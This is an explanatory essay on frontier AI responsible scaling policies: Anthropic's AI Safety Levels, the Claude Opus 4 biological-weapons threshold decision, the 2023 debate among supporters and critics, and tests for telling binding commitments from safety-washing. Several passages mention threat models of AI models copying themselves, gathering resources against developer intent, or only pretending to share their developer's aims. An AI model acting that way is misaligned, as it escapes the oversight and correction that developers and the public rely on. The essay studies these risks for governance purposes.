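# Do responsible scaling policies bind AI developers? The 2023 predictions judged against the record

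## What a responsible scaling policy is

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models states in advance which dangerous abilities would make its current precautions inadequate and what it will do before going further. "Scaling" means making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Other developers have since published similar documents under various names. The general term is frontier safety framework, or framework for short. Supporters and critics have argued from the start over whether a framework constrains the company that writes it.

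METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, supplied the definition. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It went by the name ARC Evals until December 2023, and it had advised Anthropic on the policy. By its definition, an RSP sets out how capable a model the developer can safely manage with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models, or to keep making them more capable, until those protections improve. METR wanted every policy to cover five things:

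- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue
- the protections a developer needs in order to contain the risk
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs
- the response if a model passes a limit and the protections are not ready, including whether the developer is prepared to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check what the company does and nobody rewrites the policy in a hurry or out of sight

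The core of a responsible scaling policy is the if-then commitment, a developer's promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place first. METR's example was a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would need a reliable way to stop users from getting that help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without any of the developer's restrictions. A developer that can't reliably stop users from getting the help should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If its security is too weak to prevent theft, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is strong enough.

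### From threat to safeguard

A policy starts from the harm that the developer wants to prevent. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic thought such a catastrophe could happen in two ways. People might misuse a model to mount cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or a model might act on its own, copying itself and gathering resources in ways its developer never intended.

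The capability threshold is the level of ability at which existing safeguards are no longer enough. For misuse, Anthropic set it at the point where access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left other companies' language models out of that baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert several hours, such as writing a program that spreads itself across poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, since a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably learn to do so reliably. It reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

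Both thresholds concern what a model can do, which may differ from what it will do for a customer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Anthropic judged that anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Testers therefore try to test versions that do not refuse.

Evaluations, the tests for whether a model has reached a threshold, need a safety margin. A model gains ability throughout its training, but testers can examine it only at intervals, and a serious test takes time. A poor score shows only that the testers failed to draw out the dangerous ability, and somebody with better tools may succeed later. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early. It promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that converts improvements in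 training methods into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. It aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the level that worried it.

The sixfold safety margin is larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, so a test should trigger before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous at effective compute D, so that the test triggers at D/6. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the trigger at one test. By the next scheduled test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, to about two-thirds of D. That test triggers, and training can continue for a while as the testers finish. If the margin were three instead of six, a model just short of the trigger would reach about 4D/3 by the next test, a third beyond the danger level.

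All of this assumes that testers can measure how far a model is from being dangerous. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it could not do this confidently in the first year and relied on rough predictions instead in one domain. Later versions dropped the fixed factor.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. Each level adds to the safeguards of the one below. It includes containment measures, which the company must have in place before it trains or stores a model, and deployment measures, which it must have in place before anyone, including its employees, uses the model.

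| Level | Models that call for it | Main safeguards in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use; Anthropic put its models of 2023 here | Training to refuse harmful requests, usage rules, security against opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security against theft by criminals and terrorists, automated detection of misuse, attack-testing by experts before release |
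| ASL-4 and above | Undefined in 2023 | Undefined in 2023 |

Anthropic left the ASL-4 row blank on purpose. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model, and Anthropic thought that any rules it wrote for one would almost certainly not last. It promised to define each level before training models at the level below, so it would define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model further. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in some field, or might be able to survive and replicate in the real world. The safeguards might include evidence that the model would not try to undermine its developer's controls, which no one knew how to produce in 2023. The first policy promised to write rules for the most dangerous models, but outsiders could not yet judge how strict those rules would be.

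### When the safeguards are not ready

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set out what the company would do when a test triggered. If the next level's containment measures were ready, it would activate them and continue training. If not, it would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would develop new tests and revise the policy. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and met its containment requirements. If the model had already gone past that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its senior officers would consider deleting them. Anthropic added that it would manage its finances so that it could afford to keep this pause commitment.

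The company makes these decisions itself. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Before deploying a model, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, of their decision. Changes to the policy need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect. This procedure makes it difficult to change the policy without public notice, but the company can still remove a rule that has become burdensome.

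Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals continue without equivalent ones. METR justified such a clause in 2023 on the grounds that the policies could leave the world worse off if cautious developers stopped and careless ones did not. It suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits after exhausting the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its safeguards substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, but its later wording was broader. A competitor clause makes a developer's commitments depend on how other companies behave, which the developer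 also judges for itself.

### A worked example: the biological weapons threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide which safeguards its new model, Claude Opus 4, required. The relevant threshold in version 2.2 of its policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. Anthropic measured this help against what such people could have done with the resources available in 2023.

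In one of the tests, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had ordinary internet access, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans, which averaged 25 percent without the model and 63 percent with it. The ratio of these scores, 2.53, is called the "uplift". In its threat analysis, Anthropic had classed an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and 5 or more as significant additional risk.

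So the ratio was below the 2.8 limit, and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic still concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. The groups were small and each average had a spread of 13 points, so another set of participants might well have produced a ratio above 2.8. Other tests also made the threshold hard to rule out. On one of two long virology tasks the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a positive sign of ASL-3 ability, and on the other it scored 0.72, in the range that called for further study. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model for three days, saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. However, a written plan is weak evidence that someone could make a weapon, which also takes materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

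Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a report for TIME, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that in an unclear case "we want to bias towards caution". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with it, had shown an uplift of 1.70 and stayed at ASL-2.

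Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company switched on. Separate AI models, called classifiers, scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring to find what the classifiers miss, and rewards outside researchers who report ways around the classifiers. To protect the model weights, it requires two people to authorise access and limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit slows down copying and makes a thief easier to catch.

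Anthropic could release the model without delay because it had begun preparing these measures after its previous model, when it saw the threshold coming. If they had not been ready, version 2.2 allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers in the dangerous field. Without those, the company would have had to withdraw the model from use or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training on any model of equal or greater ability until it met the ASL-3 security standard.

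Two company officers weighed the uplift figure of 2.53 against the other evidence and chose the more cautious option. The figure was inconclusive, so less cautious officers could have cited it as a reason to stay at ASL-2.

### Who adopted frameworks

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to publish similar frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By early 2026, twelve companies, including Anthropic, had adopted a framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance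 research organisation GovAI.

All of these companies acted voluntarily. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and it described RSPs as a first step that developers could take themselves while regulation was still needed. Perrigo pointed out that when Claude Opus 4 was released, a company could change or abandon its policy at will, it alone judged whether it was complying, and the only outside penalty for a breach was possible damage to its reputation.

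## What supporters and critics predicted in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the main alternative to responsible scaling policies was a pause. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A responsible scaling policy would let companies keep training such models until a test showed danger. Many supporters and critics of the policies knew one another and feared the same catastrophes. For several weeks they argued over whether voluntary promises would lead to stricter rules or replace them. They argued mostly on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk.

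### From company promises to law

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, gave the most complete account of how the policies might succeed. He distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He thought careful engineers could already do capability evaluations reliably. Nobody knew how to do safety evaluations, which he expected to require tools for understanding what goes on inside a model.

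His route to safety went roughly as follows:

1. AI companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and to resume only when they meet set safety targets.
2. While models are still weak, capability evaluations are enough to show that they could not take control from people, and companies work mainly on security and misuse. For stronger models, every policy states openly that nobody yet knows what would count as proof of safety.
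3. Governments see the system in place and use it as the basis for binding regulation.
4. Researchers learn to inspect a model well enough to rule out that it is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Governments make passing such an inspection a legal condition for building models that might be able to take over.
5. Companies that reach this level either pass or have to stop. Those that have to stop move their resources from scaling to understanding the models they have.

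Hubinger called this "one particular story of success" and said he did not expect it to happen by default. So a failure at one of these steps would not mean he forecast wrongly, but it would rule out the route he recommended.

He argued for starting with companies because voluntary commitments had often shaped later regulation, and because governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of the firms have accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it. He also argued that early successes bring influence, citing research that American presidents tend to gain power in Congress by winning votes there. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could support the policies too, because if they were right, the thresholds would never restrict anyone. And companies would find it easier to sign because the strictest conditions applied only to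 models that did not yet exist.

That last advantage is also a weakness, because a company that gives up future profits more readily than present ones will find it easier to make a promise while the threshold is far away than to keep it once a valuable model reaches the threshold. Hubinger answered that the promise would be law by then.

The fourth step required a scientific breakthrough as well as a political one. When commenters on Hubinger's post objected to this, he replied that every account of how AI might go well has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. He was more worried that governments would fail to make the new inspections mandatory once they existed.

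METR, another supporter, thought it "realistic to hope" that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while companies gained practice in running the tests. Governments could later draw on this experience when writing rules, and hire the people who had it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the same line in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he called RSPs a prototype for regulation and said they were not meant to replace it. He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would improve on one another's ideas and governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes with real oversight. He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's text into law.

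Amodei also argued that the policy was already affecting how Anthropic worked. The company had written the policy's requirements into its product and research plans, so a missed safety deadline could delay training or a launch. The security and testing teams had needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. If he was right, a policy could change a company's behaviour without causing a pause.

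### A pause that more people could accept

Some leading supporters thought a pause would be better. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, wrote in October that in an ideal world developers would stop immediately until they were better prepared. He thought a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause that also covered chip production would reduce risk more than even very good company policies. But he considered such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he was unsure that a narrower one would help. If only Western countries stopped large training runs, chips would keep accumulating and allow a burst of faster progress later, and development might move to places with laxer rules.

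Christiano claimed that even a preliminary voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's, made particular safeguards urgent and raised the chance that the company would pause if it could not put them in place quickly. He also claimed that a policy gave outsiders something definite to criticise. He thought that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten.

Christiano thought responsible scaling policies could not replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee the ones that did. He also thought the public should demand more safety than developers would choose for themselves. He supported the policies partly because he believed they would make effective regulation more likely, and he wrote that he would have had serious reservations if he had believed they would make it less likely. Much of his case depended on this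 belief, but it was one of the least tested. He admitted that he was no expert, and his impression came from talking to people who knew more about policy.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But he worried about a partial pause. He thought a ban with loopholes might drive out cautious developers and leave the field to careless ones. A ban on large training runs that did not restrict work on chips and training methods might, in his view, lead to a sudden leap in AI capabilities and a more intense international race.

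Karnofsky's main argument for RSPs was that they could unite people who disagreed about the danger. Some thought catastrophic risks were far-fetched. Others expected safety research to keep up, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Few of these people would support an immediate stop, but they might all agree that certain test results would justify one. He thought it was most valuable to establish that the world needed to prepare for a pause, since people could revise the conditions later. He expected this wider agreement to make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get.

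### Could the promises stop anything?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic's policy would ever hold the company back. When he argued the point with Hubinger in late October, Hubinger cited Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Habryka replied that the procedures required before training could continue were a list of security measures. They would cost money, but Anthropic knew how to carry them out and could do so whenever it liked. He could not picture a situation in which the company wanted to continue but couldn't.

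Hubinger accepted that this was a fairly weak commitment if judged as a pause. He argued that the order of events still mattered, because Anthropic would have to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready. Much therefore depended on how the company later defined ASL-4.

Habryka turned the disagreement into a prediction market on whether the security requirements would lead Anthropic to stop scaling for a month or more. He and Hubinger would judge the outcome when Anthropic reached ASL-4, or earlier if the answer was no longer likely to change. If Anthropic replaced the commitments with new ones that were not clearly stronger, Habryka would count that as a "no", because the originals would not have mattered. Early traders put the chance of a pause at about 35 percent, and that estimate later fell to 11 percent. Only 29 people had traded, with play money, so these figures are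 weak evidence of what informed people believed. One trader complained that even a token pause would count, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5 percent.

Another objection was that Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined. Habryka discussed this with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue. Both described the policy as an IOU because it promised to settle the most important questions later. Greenblatt gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would publish tests for ASL-4 and some specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed with the number, but argued that in the other 40 percent of cases, Anthropic would have gained the support of people worried about AI without ever delivering what it had promised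 them.

Habryka also feared that by then few people would be in a position to complain. Most people working on AI safety already had jobs at the companies building the most advanced models, and their careers would depend more and more on good relations with those companies. Greenblatt was less worried, because he expected METR, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's own staff to hold the company to account. He thought a written policy would make it easier for employees to object or alert outsiders. He later wished he had said that companies would probably not pause on their own.

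Critics also warned that tests could give false comfort. In the comments on METR's September post, Habryka argued that a company that must meet a safety measure before continuing will find ways to meet it without becoming safe. Its models would look less dangerous until they were powerful enough for the hidden danger to be disastrous. Another commenter pointed out that a policy can respond only to the risks its tests detect. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious problem. He left the highest levels blank partly because he thought any measure of understanding written in 2023 would probably test the wrong thing.

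Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, thought the approach left out the central element of risk management. In industries such as nuclear power, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe an accident it will accept. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and harm of each, and makes changes until the total risk falls below the limit. American regulators, for instance, require that a reactor design should be expected to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years.

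The first RSPs set no such limit. Anthropic's policy described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If the unlikely event happened, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. He raised the same objection to one of METR's example thresholds, which a model would reach if it let most people with a life sciences degree develop a biological weapon about as well as a specialist. He asked why the threshold was "most" of them, and whether it would be acceptable if a tenth could do it.

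He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction, and their answers were above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. This informal poll is weak evidence about the true risk, but it shows why he objected to the word "responsible". Some people who took the danger seriously thought that a company could follow its policy exactly and still impose a risk that no other industry would be allowed to impose.

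Finally, Campos objected to the competitor clause, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that every leading developer believed it was one of the careful ones, so each could use the clause to justify continuing development. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, but thought it wrong for any company to decide on society's behalf to raise the risk of catastrophe.

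### The danger of false reassurance

The critics' other main fear was political. Akash Wasil, who posted on LessWrong as Orpheus16, worried in a reply to Hubinger that policymakers would get "a misleadingly positive impression of RSPs". He said a good policy would name specific tests for specific abilities, set exact scores at which the company would stop, and include safeguards with reasons to believe they would work. The existing policy seemed to him like a promise to work out the hard parts later. One reader replied that Anthropic and METR had not been reckless, since nobody knew how to write the policy Wasil wanted. Wasil agreed, and said they should be telling governments that nobody knew how.

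Wasil thought that the timing made this urgent. The British government was about to host its AI summit and wanted to show voters that it was doing something serious. If companies offered a mild measure, the government might accept it and lose the chance to pass something stronger. He also feared that the policies would put the burden of proof in the wrong place, by letting companies continue until somebody showed that a model was dangerous. In other hazardous industries, a firm has to show that its product is safe. Karnofsky answered that it depended on how much proof was required. He argued that if a developer had to show that its model could never become dangerous, even if it were stolen and improved with later techniques, nobody would know how to comply, and the rule would amount to an immediate pause.

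Campos made a related charge of "overselling" and "underdelivering". METR had described what an ideal policy might contain, and Anthropic had written an actual one. Supporters could answer criticism of Anthropic's policy by pointing to METR's ideal, or by saying that later versions would be more ambitious. Campos knew of no industry that had tightened its own rules substantially within a few years. Aviation had done it over decades, after many crashes. He expected companies to press governments to adopt the weak version, and governments to have trouble telling it from the ideal because the differences lay in details nobody had quantified. One supporter replied that everyone already agreed the current policies were insufficient, and that the important question was whether adopting them made better regulation easier or harder to get later. This supporter expected many more opportunities to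 legislate as AI grew in economic importance.

The harshest attack came from Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), they accused people in the AI safety community of misstating their views. They wrote that many of these people privately believed all progress towards human-level AI would stop in a saner world, but supported RSPs much more loudly. As a result, Leahy and Gabe said, they kept hearing that theirs was a minority opinion and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They accused Amodei of using the policy to make a moratorium look extreme. They also criticized Christiano for "the loudest silence" and wrote that others were using his RSPs "to safety-wash scaling".

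Commenters objected to the word "lying". One argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is what a legislature might pass. Another suggested that many of the people accused might not think all progress should stop. The charge was also partly out of date almost immediately, since Christiano and Karnofsky both set out their views on a pause that same week. But these replies did not address Leahy and Gabe's further point that an honest second choice can still weaken the first if opponents present it as the reasonable middle ground.

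"Safety-washing" had already come up as a possibility in the September comments on METR's post. One commenter welcomed the new habit of testing and monitoring, and hoped it would force companies to state their plans clearly enough for others to criticise them, but warned that the effect could be very negative if companies used the policies for safety-washing. Another agreed that this was a "potential use". A month later, Leahy and Gabe claimed that it was happening. They cited their own conversations with investors, politicians and others, which outsiders cannot check.

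Supporters took the worry seriously. Hubinger wrote that he "definitely" shared the fear that the policies would look adequate to governments without being adequate, and gave it as a reason to press for better ones. The first version of METR's text, which a forum member shared on LessWrong as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, introduced the policies as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. On 26 October, after readers complained that it seemed to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, METR added its statement that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

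By November, supporters and critics publicly agreed that voluntary promises would not be enough. They disagreed about how the promises would affect the chances of legislation. Karnofsky thought there was little to lose. If politicians wanted much stricter rules than companies did, he argued, they would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If they did not, the industry's acceptance of conditional pauses would still be a great gain. Wasil had already argued, in his comment on Hubinger's post, that political will was not fixed, and that a moratorium would become less realistic the more often respected organisations called it unrealistic.

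### Seven claims to check

These arguments contain few real forecasts. In two cases somebody attached a probability or a bet:

1. Anthropic will define ASL-4 in time. Greenblatt put this at about 60 percent, and Habryka roughly agreed. It comes true if Anthropic publishes ASL-4 tests and specific safeguards before it has an ASL-3 model, and fails if a model reaches ASL-3 first. The number itself is hard to score, because it assumed two years without an ASL-3 model and Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards after about twenty months.
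2. The security requirements will not force Anthropic to pause. Habryka held this view. A delay of at least a month in developing more powerful models, because the required security was not ready, would prove him wrong. He is right if Anthropic reaches ASL-4 without one. The same test can be applied to any other developer's thresholds.

Three more are hopes, which their authors thought achievable but did not predict:

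3. Other companies will adopt similar policies. METR hoped for more than one reasonably strong policy within a few months, and Hubinger wanted as many as possible. The dates of the policies settle the first half of this. Whether they are strong depends on whether they say what would make the company stop.
4. Governments will turn the policies into law. Hubinger, Amodei and METR all hoped for this. A law that requires developers of the most capable models to have such a framework and follow it would confirm it. Continued reliance on voluntary promises would count against it.
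5. The law will contain hard limits. This was Hubinger's hope, and it requires much more than the previous one. It comes true if a law forbids a company to train or release a model past some threshold until it passes a test that the company did not write. It fails if the law leaves each company to choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version.

The last two are warnings:

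6. The commitments will give way under competition. Campos and Wasil both pointed to the competitor clause. A developer that loosens its safeguards or drops a promise because of its rivals would bear them out. The best evidence against them would be a developer that keeps an expensive safeguard while a rival releases an equally capable model without it.
7. The policies will displace stronger rules. Wasil feared this, and Leahy and Gabe believed that it had begun. It would take evidence that officials or legislators rejected or weakened a stricter measure because companies already had frameworks. A law that goes further than the companies' own policies would support Karnofsky's view that politicians would treat them as a minimum. The mere absence of strict laws would not decide the matter, since there may never have been enough political support to pass them.

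## How to tell a binding commitment from safety-washing

A framework is binding if it changes what a company does when the company has reason not to comply. If a developer would have tested its model for biological weapons knowledge anyway, a promise to do so changes nothing. Safety-washing means presenting a policy as more protective than it is, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A policy can be neither binding nor safety-washing, as when a company publishes a weak policy and admits that it is weak. It can also be both, as when a company faithfully keeps a small promise while letting the public believe it has made a large one.

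### Law, reputation and launch requirements

A policy is legally binding if a court or regulator can punish a breach even if the company no longer agrees with the rule. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

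A policy can also bind through reputation, because customers, employees and officials may think less of a company that breaks its word. This works best when the promise is definite enough for people to notice the breach. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment made it riskier for the company to release a model without adequate safeguards, because the release would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction if a company publishes a report that admits the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead. Even so, they had thought Anthropic unlikely to pause.

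Third, a policy can bind a company through internal rules that staff treat as launch requirements. A safety test then works like a legal review. The product manager schedules it, and the release waits for it without a new debate each time. Amodei claimed in 2023 that Anthropic's policy already worked this way. Such a rule can be strong without any law behind it, because an engineer who skips the test has to answer to a manager. It is weakest at the top of the company, where the people who can change the launch requirements are also under the most pressure to launch. Outsiders rarely see these rules or how the company applies them.

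### Five tests

An invented developer, Tarn, can illustrate five questions to ask about any framework.

*Did the company write down a measurable trigger beforehand?* Suppose a company's framework requires stronger security once a model solves 60 percent of a fixed set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 64 percent. Anyone who sees the score can tell that the company must strengthen its security. If the framework required this only for "severe" cyber risk, the company could see the score and then decide that "severe" started at 80 percent. Real frameworks often resemble the vaguer version. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

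One sign that a commitment binds is that the company gave something up because of it. Suppose a company finishes a model in March but holds it back until May because the classifiers its framework requires still let dangerous answers through. A rival releases a similar model in April and wins some of its customers. That is good evidence that the framework binds. But if the company's new data centre was also late, and it could not have served the model before May anyway, the delay is not evidence that the framework binds. Running classifiers that block harmless questions and annoy paying customers can also be a sacrifice. In each case, judging whether the rule made a difference requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which outsiders can only estimate.

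*Did the company change the rule before or after it began to restrict a model?* Tarn raises its threshold from 60 to 80 percent, explaining that real attackers have little use for the easier tasks. If its best model scores 20 percent at the time, the change looks like learning. If Tarn makes the change nine days before launching the model that scored 64, the explanation may still be true, but it is harder to believe. Timing alone is not conclusive, because a company learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. Stelling and colleagues point out that without the company's reasons and a record of the old wording, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

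*Can an outsider check?* If Tarn announces only that it has met its security standard, readers have to take its word, which they wouldn't if an independent firm tried to steal the model weights and published its own account of the attempt. Many arrangements fall in between, such as an auditor who sees only what Tarn chooses to show and needs Tarn's permission to publish. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. The scope of a review matters too. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not of whether those procedures kept the risk down. Outside audits may soon be more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December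 to hire external safety auditors.

*Who can waive it?* Suppose Tarn's safety committee votes against a launch and the chief executive launches anyway. Tarn has followed its policy if the framework gives the chief executive the last word, but has broken it if only the board may overrule the committee. OpenAI's framework is closer to the first arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse them. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them, is also a waiver, and the least careful rival can trigger it for every developer that has one.

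### Why a quiet record proves little

If no model has reached a threshold, nobody knows whether the company would honour the commitment attached to it. A model may also have reached the threshold without the company admitting it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself has made a version of this point about its older policy, under which declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. When a developer reports that its models remain below a threshold, the report may be correct, the tests may be too weak to detect the capability, or the people judging the results may have leaned towards the convenient answer.

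A rule that a company meets on time is almost as hard to interpret. If a model reaches a threshold and the required safeguards are ready the same day, the rule may have been demanding and the company may have spent a year preparing, as supporters of the frameworks hoped. Or the company may have required only what it was going to build anyway. Habryka's prediction that security requirements would never force Anthropic to pause has the same problem. He could win the bet because the requirements were easy, or because the company took them seriously and started early.

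An outsider learns little from seeing a company meet its own rule on time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a rule is equally likely to be demanding or lax, and that companies meet demanding rules on time in 80 percent of cases and lax ones in 99 percent. If the company meets the rule on time, the probability that the rule is demanding falls only from 50 percent to about 45. If the safeguards are late and the company holds the model back, the probability rises to about 95 percent, because a lax rule hardly ever causes a delay. Such delays are therefore much more informative than on-time launches, but they are also rarer. Where there has been no delay, the best evidence is what the company spent on safeguards before it reached the threshold, and whether rivals without the rule built the same ones.

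### Can a company bind itself with a rule it can rewrite?

Some critics think that no voluntary framework can pass these tests when it matters. Their argument has four premises:

1. A promise is a commitment only if it limits what the promisor can do later.
2. A developer writes its own framework and can change any part of it without an outsider's consent.
3. It has most reason to change a rule when the rule becomes expensive to keep.
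4. So whenever a rule would make a difference, the developer can remove it instead of obeying it.

They conclude that the framework does not limit the developer and is not a commitment.

The second premise is close to the companies' own description. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, points out that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers saw as weakening it. The paper also supports the third premise, arguing that when one company lowers its standards, others have a market incentive to follow.

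Having to change a policy publicly may discourage a company from weakening it. Anthropic follows a fixed amendment procedure and publishes a changelog and redlines, which mark what it has added and deleted. Employees and journalists can therefore see which promise has been removed, and the company has to defend the change. But this deters the company only if the people who notice can do something about it, and the procedure gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say but no veto. People may also react less when changes are frequent. By July 2026 Anthropic's changelog listed nine versions, five of them from that year.

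Another reply is that rules for a new technology have to be revisable. If Anthropic had been unable to amend its first policy, it would have had to keep pretending that it could measure the sixfold safety margin. Williams and Freund also think that frameworks must change as models and risks do, and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early. This is a good reason for somebody to have the power to revise the rules, but not for the company to hold that power alone. In aviation, regulators amend the rules, not airlines. A developer could also limit its own power, for example by promising not to weaken a rule while testing a model that the rule might restrict, or by waiting three months before relying on a weaker version.

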